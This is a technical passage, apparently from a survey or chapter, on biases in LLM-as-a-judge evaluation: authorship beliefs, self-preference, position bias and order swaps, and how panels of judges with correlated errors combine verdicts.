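### Readers who guess the author

People who see no label also form beliefs about who wrote a text. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalysed an experiment by Porter and Machery in which 230 people read ten unlabelled poems, five by poets such as Shakespeare and Dickinson and five by ChatGPT. Readers rated each poem's quality on a seven-point scale and then guessed whether a person or an AI had written it.

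Readers rated poems they thought were human-written 0.89 points higher than poems they thought were AI-written, after adjusting for differences between poems and between readers. Other participants in the experiment saw a label on every poem, and those told that human poets wrote the poems gave ratings 0.81 points higher than those told that an AI program did. The similarity of these two gaps is not enough to conclude that a reader's private guess biases a rating as much as a label does.

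A reader who enjoys a poem may take that enjoyment as a sign that a person wrote it. Each additional point in the rating was associated with an increase of 11.5 percentage points in the chance of a "human" guess. But something else, such as a sense that the poet meant every word, might both raise the rating and prompt a "human" guess, or readers might want their two answers to be consistent.

The order of the questions doesn't show whether readers' guesses about authorship influenced their ratings or the reverse. Readers gave their ratings first, but the consent form had told them the study was about authorship, so they may have been guessing as they read. Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025), in *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, asked for the guess first. On a scale from 0 to 4, their 126 Czech readers gave an average of 2.3 to verses they believed were human and 1.0 to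 verses they believed were AI-written. Marklová and colleagues say their data can't determine the direction either.

Beliefs about the author and ratings probably influence each other. The labelled groups show that a belief about the author can change a rating. An online test of 50 pictures, which Chen and colleagues also analysed, suggests that liking a picture also affects the belief. People were 22.1 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite. The difference was 24.8 points among those who most disliked AI art, as expected if hostility to AI lowers enjoyment. But it was still 16.6 points among those who rated AI art most highly, which hostility doesn't easily explain. Some of them may still value human authorship, so this evidence is only suggestive.

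How to correct the scores depends on whether readers rate a poem lower because they think AI wrote it, or think AI wrote it because they dislike it. In the first case, a poem wrongly taken for AI-written has lost up to 0.89 points, which should be added back. In the second, adding those points would inflate the scores of the poems that readers liked least.

Readers' guesses about authorship can distort a comparison of the two groups of poems much less than they can distort a single rating. Readers guessed correctly only 47.3% of the time, taking 61% of the AI poems and 55% of the human ones for human work. Even if the guess caused the entire 0.89-point gap between poems taken for human work and poems taken for AI work, it would have favoured the AI poems by only 0.89 × (0.61 − 0.55) ≈ 0.05 points on average. The AI poems actually led by 1.12 points.

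### What rewriting can remove

Rewriting works best on surface features that have no bearing on the quality being scored. Barkhordar and Thapa removed comments and type annotations from programs, renamed local variables and standardised the layout. The programs still passed the same tests. Before the rewriting, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose its own program over DeepSeek-V3's 75.2% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, judging the same pairs, chose Claude's 63.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs that still differed, the figures were 47.8% and 48.9%, so Claude no longer favoured its own work more than Gemini did.

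Rewriting the programs didn't make them anonymous. A trained classifier could still identify the author in 93% to 96% of pairs involving GPT-5, and in 58% to 83% of the others. Rewriting only has to remove the cues that the judge responds to. Claude appears to have responded to documentation, since it also usually preferred the documented program when judging programs by two other models.

If developers want to reward documentation or prose style, rewriting the answers removes some of that quality along with the bias. They can score correctness on a rewritten copy and style on the original. A model that is neither the judge nor a competitor should rewrite both answers. Mahbub and Feng edited only the judge's own answer, so the effect of editing both is unknown.

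A faithful rewrite can't remove a judge's agreement with an answer, because it must preserve the answer's conclusion. Suppose a judge misreads a passage and thinks the wrong option, B, is 80% likely to be correct. Its preference for familiar wording raises its chance of choosing B to 90%. Rewriting the answer might bring that back down to 80%, but the judge will still misread the passage and see an answer that argues for B. The option can't be hidden either, because the judge has to evaluate it.

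Mahbub and Feng conclude that self-preference could be eliminated completely only if the judge's verdicts didn't depend on its beliefs about what is correct. Such a judge would be useless, because it also needs those beliefs to identify right answers. The remaining bias favours any model that makes the same mistake as the judge, regardless of authorship. Correcting it requires information the judge doesn't have, such as an answer key.

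## Swapping the order of the responses

In any comparison one response has to come first, so blinding can't hide the order. A position swap can measure its effect instead.

### Separating preference from position

Call the responses X and Y, and their places in the prompt slots A and B. Write each verdict as a number that is positive when the judge favours slot A. Gondara and colleagues used a scale from +2 ("A much better") through 0 (a tie) to −2 ("B much better"). Let q be the judge's preference for X over Y, and b its preference for slot A. With X in slot A for the first verdict and in slot B for the second:

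v1 = q + b

v2 = −q + b

The sign of q changes because X has moved, while b stays the same because it belongs to the slot. Subtracting one equation from the other removes b, and adding them removes q:

q = (v1 − v2) / 2

b = (v1 + v2) / 2

Suppose the judge's average verdict is 1.0 with X first and 0.2 with Y first. Then q = (1.0 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.4 and b = (1.0 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.6. The judge favoured slot A both times, so swapping the order changed the winner from X to Y, even though the judge slightly prefers X. This happens whenever b is larger than q in absolute value.

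A single order gives only the sum, 1.0, which fits a strong preference for X just as well as a strong preference for slot A. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result for the log-odds of a judge's choice. Most judges return a choice rather than a probability, so analysts usually have to estimate b from many swapped pairs.

Gondara and colleagues had three judges compare 500 responses each with a fixed reference response, in both orders. They also had the judges compare the reference response with itself:

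| Judge | Preference q | Position bias b | Ties on identical texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.52 | −0.33 | 95.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −0.16 | −0.33 | 99.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | −0.07 | +0.89 | 42.3% |

The negative values of q are expected, because the reference was an above-average response. DeepSeek and Qwen tended to favor the response in the second slot. Nemotron favored the one in the first slot so strongly that its verdicts reflected little besides position.

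A simpler test is to give the judge two identical texts, since any preference must then be due to position. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measures position bias this way, as the share of verdicts for slot A minus the share for slot B. But this test would have shown little position bias in DeepSeek and Qwen. With so many ties, their average verdict on identical texts can't have been more than about 0.08 from zero, compared with −0.33 on different texts. A judge can recognise identical texts and call a tie, but still favour one slot when the texts differ.

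The equations also assume that position adds the same amount to every verdict, which fails at the ends of the scale. If q is 1.5 and b is 1, the first verdict should be 2.5 but is recorded as 2, the top of the scale. The second is −0.5, so the formulas give 1.25 for q and 0.75 for b.

With more than two options, reversing the order isn't enough. *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) rotates the list so that each option appears in each position once, then averages the log-probabilities. Even after this averaging, reversing the list changed the answer on 13.8% of items in one dataset and 18.3% in another, because rotation doesn't change which options are next to each other.

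### Why a source label survives the swap

A source label moves with its response, so its effect changes sign along with q. Suppose the judge from the example sees a label on Y that is worth 0.7 points more than the label on X. The verdicts become:

v1 = 0.4 − 0.7 + 0.6 = 0.3

v2 = −0.4 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 0.9

Half the sum is still 0.6, so the swap measures position bias correctly. Half the difference is now −0.3, so the corrected score favours Y, although X has better content. The swap also doesn't remove the effect of anything else that moves with the response, including its length, its style and the judge's guess about who wrote it.

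Removing the label effect also requires swapping the labels. With the labels swapped, the verdicts are 1.7 and −0.5, and half their difference is 1.1. The average of −0.3 and 1.1 is 0.4, the original preference. This takes four judgments per pair, two orders for each assignment of labels.

### How often the order changes the verdict

A judge may also change its verdict at random, so its flip rate after a swap should be compared with its flip rate when the same question is repeated in the same order. Huang, Song and Chen (2026), in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, tested five judges on 616 pairs of edited images, each pair made from the same image and instruction. Swapping the order reversed 60.9% of Qwen3.5-Plus's verdicts, while repeating the question in the same order reversed 10.5%, so order accounts for most of the reversals after a swap. The other judges were steadier, but all five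 reversed more verdicts after a swap than after a repeat.

The flip rate also depends on how the verdict is read. Some pipelines take whichever verdict has the higher probability as the judge's first word, instead of letting the judge write an answer. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, examined 924 pairs on which the judge would have started with something other than a verdict. The flip rate was 89.7% when they used the first word and 47.5% when the judge wrote its answer. Auditors should therefore read verdicts the same way as the pipeline they are checking.

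The largest study of position bias in recent judges is by Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*. They collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 AI judges on three benchmarks in March and April 2026. They measured position bias on MT-Bench, a set of general conversations, showing every pair in both orders:

position bias = |share of verdicts for slot A − 0.5|

The values ran from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. These four judges show how position bias relates to other measures of reliability:

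| Judge | Agreement with itself on repeats (1 is perfect) | Position bias | Flips on MT-Bench | Flips on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |

Qwen was the most repeatable judge but also showed the most position bias. A judge that always chose the first response would be perfectly repeatable, so repeatability doesn't measure position bias. Minimax's verdicts changed after a swap about as often as Qwen's on MT-Bench, but this was due to inconsistency more than position bias. They often changed even when the order stayed the same, and they barely favoured either slot.

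The position-bias figures also have a problem. If a judge never returns a tie, a response that wins in both orders gives slot A one win out of two, so only flipped pairs can move slot A's share of wins away from 0.5. The bias then can't exceed half the flip rate, or about 0.095 for Qwen, but the reported figure is 0.192, twice that limit. Either the figures are the gap between the two slots' win rates, or ties are lowering slot A's share. If ties are the cause, a judge that returns many of them would look biased even if it favoured neither slot.

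Norman and colleagues recommend five checks before anyone relies on a judge:

1. Report agreement with human labels after correcting for chance, using Cohen's kappa: (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).
2. Judge every pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Repeat the evaluation at least three times, with sampling randomness turned off and no reuse of stored answers.
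4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
5. If agreement on repeats exceeds 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The second and fifth checks are the most useful here, but a threshold of 0.10 is lenient. DeepSeek V3.2 passes with a bias of 0.094, although swapping the order changed 18.8% of its verdicts on JudgeBench, a benchmark of objectively correct and incorrect answers. The case for the first check is sound, but Norman and colleagues overstate the effect of correcting for chance. They attribute the drop in Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement on MT-Bench, from 0.849 to a kappa of 0.511, to chance agreement. If the three labels were equally common, chance agreement would be one third and kappa would be about 0.77. Most of the drop is probably because the raw figure leaves out pairs that people called ties.

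The researchers also suppressed the reasoning of models that normally reason before answering, so those judges' position bias may differ in ordinary use.

### Rules for combining two orders

Once a developer has two verdicts, or has decided to pay for only one, some rule must turn them into a label. These are the results for the worked example, in which q is 0.4 and b is 0.6:

| Rule | Judge calls per pair | Result | Data lost |
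|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 1 | X or Y, depending on the order | None |
| Average the verdicts | 2 | X by 0.4 | None |
| Call disagreement a tie | 2 | Tie | Weak preferences |
| Discard disagreements | 2 | No label | The whole pair |

Randomising the order takes the least work. It gives each response the same chance of appearing in the favoured position, though it doesn't correct any single verdict. Before there were AI judges, *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs* applied the idea to search engines, where people tend to click on higher results. Its method swaps neighbouring results half the time and compares how often people click on each one when it is the lower of the two. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) randomises the order when collecting rewards.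 It also reports that the judge RRM-7B scored either 75.8 or 29.6 on the same benchmark, depending on the order of the responses.

Averaging uses all the information in both verdicts, but averaging probabilities understates the size of a lead, even though it gets the direction right. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), an early study of training on AI preferences, averaged the judge's probabilities from the two orders. Suppose that X leads by 1 in log-odds and that whichever response comes first gains 2. X wins with probability 95% when it is first (log-odds of 3) and 27% when it is second (log-odds of −1). The average is 61%, which corresponds to a lead of only 0.45. Averaging the log-odds instead gives (3 − 1) / 2 = 1, the correct lead. Randomizing the order understates the lead in the same way as averaging probabilities, because X wins 61% of the time over many such pairs.

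Calling disagreement a tie suits comparisons between models. In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared research proposals from four models in 1,200 pairs. In 250 of them, the two orders gave different winners or at least one gave a tie. The ranking of the models was the same whether the researchers left these pairs out or counted them as ties. When they assigned all 250 in the most damaging way, the top two models stayed above the bottom two, but the order within each half could change. They also treat the pair as the unit of analysis, because counting the two orders as independent evidence would double the apparent sample size.

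Discarding costs the most data. Huang and colleagues compared it with using one order, counting a verdict as correct if it matched the human preference:

| Judge | Correct, one order | Pairs kept after discarding | Correct among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | 80.8% | 89.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 88.5% | 76.7% | 91.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.8% | 79.4% | 92.8% |
| VIEScore, run on GPT-4o | 72.6% | 63.5% | 82.7% |
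| Qwen3.5-Plus | 49.9% | 31.1% | 36.7% |

Discarding pairs where a judge's verdict changes with the order raises accuracy for four judges, largely because the remaining pairs are easier. Per 100 pairs, Kimi gives about 86 correct and 12 wrong verdicts in one order. Discarding leaves 74 correct and 6 wrong, so it removes two correct verdicts for every wrong one. A verdict that stays the same in both orders can still be wrong. Qwen's consistent verdicts were wrong more than half the time, so something about the images other than their position must have misled it.

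A developer can discard less by judging each criterion separately and dropping only those whose verdict changes when the responses are swapped. *CriterAlign* (2026) does this for code and reports removing about 34% of its criterion judgments, although its totals before and after removal work out to 26%.

Evaluators can also swap only a sample of pairs, estimate b from it and correct the remaining verdicts. *DIAL* (2026) similarly estimates order effects separately from the judges' alignment with human preferences. Swapping one pair in twenty would take 1.05 calls per pair instead of 2, but the estimate may not apply to a different task. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) examined which slot a judge favoured when its two verdicts disagreed. GPT-5.4-mini favoured the first slot in 97% of these cases when it compared the readability of school texts, but in only 3% when it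 compared student essays. Applying a correction from one task to the other would have made the bias worse.

### Flips on close pairs

Flips are most common when the judge sees little difference. For the benchmark of financial questions in *FrontierFinance*, Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026) had three judges decide which of two questions was harder and rate their confidence. Swapping the order in 20,000 pairs flipped 7% of the combined verdicts. The rate was 28% for verdicts with the lowest confidence, 11% for those in the middle and 2% for those with the highest. Individual judges flipped 11% to 21% of their verdicts. Refitting the difficulty ranking on the swapped verdicts barely changed it (rank correlation 0.996).

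Brocai and Becker argue that flip rates make judges look worse than they are. A flip rate counts every reversal equally, however far apart the two texts' scores are. In the Bradley–Terry model, reversing a verdict changes its log-probability by the gap between the scores. If the gap is 0.1, the weaker text has a 48% chance of winning, so a reversal is unsurprising. If the gap is 3, that chance is only 5%, so a reversal is strong evidence of an error.

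A test of the argument used six small judges, 200 school texts that teachers had compared for readability, and 200 student essays with human grades. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini picked the same winner in both orders for 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the most different quarter. Gemma 3 4B did so for only 22% of all pairs, yet its ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with the human one. GPT-5.4-nano was consistent on 78% of pairs, but its correlation was barely higher, at 0.69.

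Across the 12 combinations of judge and dataset, ranking accuracy had a correlation of 0.90 with consistency on the most different pairs, 0.56 with consistency on all pairs, and 0.25 with consistency on the closest pairs. Only the first was statistically significant, but as Brocai and Becker acknowledge, a test with 12 data points from six judges can easily miss a real correlation of 0.56. The results support checking clearly different pairs separately. They don't establish that the overall flip rate is useless, and Brocai and Becker say explicitly that the results don't make position bias harmless.

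### When each pair is a training example

A ranking can tolerate flips because each item appears in many comparisons. *FrontierFinance* had about 35 comparisons for each question. In preference training, a response may appear in only one pair, and both responses often come from the same model, so close pairs are common. Brocai and Becker expect close pairs to matter more as judges improve and the texts they compare become more alike.

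A wrong label on a close pair also affects training more than its small change in log-probability suggests. Training adjusts a reward model according to the slope of the log-probability, meaning how fast it changes with the gap between the two scores. If the model currently gives X a probability p of beating Y, the slope is 1 − p when X is labeled the winner and −p when Y is. Reversing the label therefore always changes the slope by 1, whether the two scores are close or far apart.

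Whether these pushes cancel depends on how the developer ordered the responses. Suppose X leads Y by 0.1 in log-odds and appearing first adds 1. Without position bias, X would win 52.5% of the time. In random order, it still wins 52.0%. If X always comes first, it wins 75%, and the reward model learns a gap of 1.1 instead of 0.1. This could happen if a script always puts the newer model's response first, and the reward model would then overrate that model's style.

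Brocai and Becker's reassurance therefore holds for training on close pairs if the order of the responses is random or balanced, but not if the order is linked to the source. Even with random order, individual labels can be wrong, which matters when a developer uses them to pick specific examples. Gondara and colleagues ran small tournaments between responses in which the first-listed response always took the first slot. For prompts with four responses, DeepSeek picked the last-listed one 44.6% of the time and Nemotron picked the first-listed one 67.5% of the time, compared with 25% if position had no effect.

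The damage to the trained models may still be small. Models trained on DeepSeek's tournament picks weren't detectably worse than models trained on its picks from other scoring formats. In this case the listing order was almost unrelated to quality, so the bias acted mostly as noise. However, the experiment could have missed differences in win rate of less than about 3 to 5 percentage points, and nobody trained a model on Nemotron's more biased picks.

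A low average bias doesn't rule out order effects on individual selections either. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* found that reordering a scoring rubric changed the top-ranked response on 21% to 38% of prompts, even for the judge with the least position bias. That experiment reordered the rubric, not the responses, but any order effect that varies from prompt to prompt could have the same result.

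Discarding inconsistent pairs can make a label effect worse. Suppose two responses, X and Y, are equally good and the judge's bias towards slot A, b, is 0.6. The judge favours slot A in both orders, so the developer drops the pair. If X has a label worth 0.7, the verdict becomes 1.3 when X is in slot A and −0.1 when X is in slot B. X now wins in both orders, and the pair stays in the training data only because of the label. Developers who filter by consistency should therefore hide or swap the labels first.

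## Combining several judges

A panel combines the verdicts of several judges, usually by averaging their scores or taking a majority vote, whereas a position swap corrects a single judge by querying it twice.

### Shared and separate errors

Each judge's score for a response can be written as:

score = quality + shared error + separate error

Each judge's score contains a shared error, which is the same for every judge on the panel, and a separate error, which is unrelated to the other judges' separate errors and includes random noise. Averaging over k judges divides the variance of the separate error by k but leaves the shared error unchanged.

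Let ρ be the correlation between two judges' errors, which is the share of each judge's error variance that comes from the shared part. If a single judge's error has variance σ², then:

variance of the panel's error = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / k)

Independent judges would have a variance of σ² divided by their number. The number of independent judges that would be as precise as the panel is therefore:

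effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

A panel of k judges provides k effective votes when the correlation between judges, ρ, is 0, and one when ρ is 1. For values in between, the number of effective votes cannot exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.25, five judges provide 2.5 effective votes and a hundred provide 3.9, and the limit for any panel is 4.

The number of effective votes measures a panel's precision but not its bias. The formula leaves out any error that is the same on every response, because a correlation only measures how errors vary together. If every judge scores every response 0.4 points too low and their other errors are independent, ρ is 0 and nine judges count as nine effective votes, but their average is still 0.4 points too low.

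### Nine judges with about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured these correlations for nine judges from seven model families. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences from the MNLI dataset and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and a judge's answer counted as wrong if it differed from their most common label.

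The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so together they provided 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Five of these judges would provide 1.96 on average, and an unlimited number of similar judges would provide only 2.56.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Some of these errors are debatable, since on 22 of the 51 pairs no label had the support of half the people. But the judges also shared a tendency to report contradictions that weren't there. They did so in about half of the 51 cases, although only 16.5% of all the pairs were contradictions.

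Kohli repeated the test on three other datasets and simulated how accurate each panel would have been if its judges had kept their error rates but voted independently:

| Dataset | Effective votes | Majority vote | Best single judge | Simulated independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
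| AlphaNLI (choosing an explanation) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench (choosing a response) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel never clearly beat its best member, though this comparison is slightly unfair to panels because a developer needs the right answers to know which judge is best. The simulation also adjusts for difficulty using only how much people disagreed. It therefore treats a pair that is easy for people but hard for every model as evidence of dependence between the judges, so part of the gap may reflect difficulty rather than a common bias.

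Changing the judges' instructions didn't help. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness left the panel with 2.15 to 2.17 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason first raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered accuracy to 69.2%. Keeping only the best judge from each family left 1.93 votes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most correlated pair, at 0.603, while the two OpenAI models had a correlation of 0.437. Choosing judges from different makers therefore doesn't ensure that their errors are independent, and developers should measure the correlation instead.

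### Repeated votes from one model

A cheaper kind of panel samples several verdicts from the same model. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested this in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* using LLMBar, a set of 419 response pairs designed to mislead judges. They set the models to answer with some randomness so that repeated votes could differ.

| Model family | Error correlation | Effective votes from five |
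|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.944 to 0.972 | 1.02 to 1.05 |
| MiniMax | 0.664 to 0.706 | 1.31 to 1.37 |

The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

The correlations are high because a judge's chance of being right varies greatly from pair to pair. A judge that is almost certain to get one pair right and another wrong will usually give the same answers when asked again. Yang and colleagues modelled this by giving each pair its own probability of a correct vote, drawn from a distribution whose spread depends on ρ. Their model's predictions of panel accuracy had a median error of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 7.8 for predictions that assumed independence.

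Mixing model families did not restore independence. The mixed panels were also less accurate than independent voting would predict, which agrees with Kohli's results.

### Diluting self-preference

A mixed panel can reduce the effect of self-preference because each judge favours a different model's answers. In the medical rankings by Ansari and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol placed its own answers 2.94 places higher than the seven other judges did, and Qwen 3.8 27B placed its own 0.32 places higher. When all eight judges' rankings count equally, each model's average rank improves by an eighth of its own bias, which is 0.37 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.04 for Qwen. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore keeps an unfair advantage over Qwen of about a third of a place. A ninth model that wasn't on the panel would get no such bonus.

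Developers could drop each judge's verdicts on its own outputs, but judges also favour related models. *Who Judges Matters* tested four families, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi, without letting any judge evaluate its own output. It measured:

family preference = support from the family's own judge − average support from the other judges

Support is the share of comparisons won, with a tie counting as half. Qwen's judge gave Qwen responses 62.0% support and the other judges gave them 54.4%, a preference of 7.6 points for its own family. Yi's preference was also 7.6 points, Gemma's was 8.4 and Llama's was 3.4. In a panel with one judge from each family, Qwen's and Yi's preferences cancel when their responses are compared, but Gemma keeps an advantage over Llama of about (8.4 − 3.4) / 4 = 1.25 points.

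Both measures compare a judge with the *other* judges. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) shows that if the average of n judges includes the judge itself, the measured bias shrinks to (n − 1) / n of its value, a 20% reduction with five judges.

The make-up of a panel can change which candidate wins. *Who Judges Matters* found that panels in which one judge came from the same model family as one candidate disagreed with the balanced panel on 18.5% of comparisons. Family preference doesn't explain all of this disagreement, because these judges were unstable anyway. Swapping the order of the responses reversed 55.4% of their verdicts.

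*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) provides more evidence that mixing judges helps, in this case when scoring texts for sentiment and toxicity. Groups of three different models, with varied prompts and rating scales, had 37.0% less bias on average than single judges for sentiment and 34.6% less for toxicity. Averaging three judges would have removed about 42% if their biases had been independent and equally likely to go either way. Using more than three judges reduced bias little further.

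### Why shared distrust survives

Averaging several judges' scores evens out the differences between them but does not remove a bias they share, and judges usually share a bias against text labelled as AI. In Haverals and Martin's literary experiment, all 13 AI judges favoured the human label, and so did people on average. If five judges take 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 points off a text labelled as AI, their average still takes off 0.4. Adding human raters would reduce the average penalty if they were less biased, but would not eliminate it.

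A majority vote can make a shared bias more decisive, because adding judges averages out their independent noise but leaves the bias in place. For example, if two responses are equally good but a label adds 0.4 to one response's score in the Bradley–Terry model, a single judge chooses that response 60% of the time. If the judges share this bias and are otherwise independent, a majority of nine chooses it 73% of the time, and a majority of 99 does so about 98% of the time.

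In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with leniency. They asked 14 judges to check AI-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most judges passed more than 96% of the valid comments but caught less than 25% of the invalid ones. A majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments. Independent errors would not have helped, because a majority of the judges must still notice the same fault. Three independent judges that each catch 25% of bad outputs catch only 16% by majority vote.

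Jain and colleagues got better results from a minority veto, which rejected a comment if at least four of the 14 judges called it invalid. The veto caught 30.9% of the invalid comments and passed 95.5% of the valid ones. But the researchers needed human-checked answers to choose the threshold of four. For 26% of the invalid comments, no judge objected, so no voting threshold could catch them.

### Weighting the votes

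More elaborate methods try to give better judges more influence or to estimate what the judges share. They need different information:

| Method | What it needs | Effect on a bias shared by all judges |
|---|---|---|
| Average or majority vote | The judges' verdicts | An average keeps it, and a majority vote can strengthen it |
| Weights based on measured reliability | Verified answers or trusted human scores | Reduces it only if some judges have less of it |
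| Dawid–Skene | Verdicts from judges whose errors are independent | Mistakes it for accuracy |
| CARE | Scores from many judges and a way to identify quality | Can reduce it if it varies between responses |

If judges err independently and each is as accurate on good outputs as on bad ones, the best weight for a judge's vote is the logarithm of its odds of being right. A judge that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the better judge outvotes five of the weaker ones. The judges in Kohli's panel had similar accuracy, and weighting their votes by accuracy raised the panel's score on MNLI only from 72.0% to 72.2%.

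Kohli also chose weights that discount judges with correlated errors. These weights raised accuracy on RewardBench from 92.7% to 94.1% but lowered it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%. They depend on many estimated correlations, and small errors in those estimates can change the weights a lot.

A judge's reliability may also vary from one response to another. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether each judge's score would be close to a human expert's, using features such as length and topic. For each response, their system picks the judges with the highest predicted reliability and weights their scores by it. They report better agreement with experts than from single judges or fixed panels. However, a weighted average with positive weights can't have a smaller penalty than its least biased judge. In the example with five judges, no such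 weighting can bring the penalty below 0.2. If the experts saw the source labels, the system might even favour judges that share the experts' expectations.

The Dawid–Skene method needs no answer key. It starts with a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority verdict, and uses these answers to estimate each judge's error rates. It then uses those rates to revise the answers, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. If seven of nine judges are biased against AI-labelled text, the two fair judges will often disagree with the provisional answers, so the method will assign them higher error rates. In Kohli's tests, the method lowered accuracy on MNLI to 70.7% and raised it on AlphaNLI to 89.5%.

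*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that when a hidden factor influences all the judges, methods that assume independence can keep making avoidable errors no matter how many judges are added. In one of its examples, every judge passes half of the good outputs and half of the bad ones, so a single vote gives no information about quality. But the judges tend to vote alike on good outputs and split on bad ones. A method that uses this difference can sort the outputs almost perfectly with enough judges, but it needs information beyond the votes to determine which pattern indicates a good output.

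In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) try to estimate the shared factors. Their method uses how the judges' scores vary together to separate a few hidden factors that affect many judges from direct links between particular judges. By default, it treats the strongest factor as quality and the others as distortions, such as a preference for long answers.

On six scoring datasets, CARE had lower error than every method it was compared with. The headline reduction of 26.8% is relative to a majority vote on one dataset. The reduction relative to a plain average on the same data was 9%. On preference and classification data, the results depended on which of two versions of CARE was used. On one set of human preferences, one version was right 69.5% of the time and the other 54.3%, compared with 63.4% for averaging. Adding a fake citation to responses moved the average score by 0.325 points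 and CARE's score by 0.233, so about 70% of the effect remained.

Kohli did not test CARE but expects methods of this kind to face the same limit as other weightings. CARE's gains suggest that this is too pessimistic when the shared error varies between responses. A general distrust of AI-labelled text is harder to correct. If half the responses have an AI label and every judge marks them down, the label moves all the judges' scores together, which is how quality behaves under CARE's default assumption. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated responses when that assumption may fail, but those raters must not see the labels either. If every response has an AI label, CARE cannot detect the penalty because it never varies.

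### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared bias

Suppose every judge scores AI-labelled responses 0.4 points lower than human-labelled ones. The AI-labelled responses might be 0.4 points worse, or they might be equally good and every judge might distrust the label. The scores are the same in both cases, so researchers can't distinguish the two by calculating correlations, agreement rates or anything else from the scores alone.

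Training judges to agree can make them less accurate. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, adjusted the ratings that ten judges gave to ten models, pulling each judge towards the panel's average. They expected part of the judges' self-preference, which had ranged from −38% to +90% on one benchmark, to cancel out in that average. On a second dataset, the method cut the spread between judges by 63.4% and raised their average correlation with human ratings from 0.65 to 0.81. A version without information about each judge's own answers cut the spread slightly more, by 66.2%, but lowered the correlation to 0.51. The plain average of the unadjusted judges had the highest correlation, at 0.89.

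Comparing judges with people is more informative. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, had five AI judges score 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages, each of which three people had also scored. The average correlations between pairs of scorers were:

| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
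| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On the first two criteria, the judges agreed with each other about as much as people did, but agreed much less with people. The formula for effective votes shows how little a larger panel would help. If the judges are interchangeable, the correlation between their average score and one person's score is:

panel–person correlation = judge–person correlation × √(effective votes)

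Here ρ is the correlation between two judges' scores. For linguistic acceptability, effective votes can't exceed 1 / 0.356 = 2.81, so the correlation between the panel's score and a person's can't exceed 0.207 × √2.81 ≈ 0.35. An unlimited panel of these judges would predict a person's score about as well as one other person does. The gap was smaller for task quality, which has checkable requirements.

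But people can make the same mistakes as the judges. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) used real outcomes as the standard, asking judges which of two versions of a web page had won a test with actual customers. Two AI models had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.74 with each other but only about 0.2 with the outcomes. Fifteen human experts on a similar task agreed with each other at 0.53, yet their majority vote was right on only 24 of 50 tests. Dooskin estimates that the fifteen experts amounted to about 1.8 effective votes. The research comes from a company that sells such predictions, but these results are unfavorable to its product.

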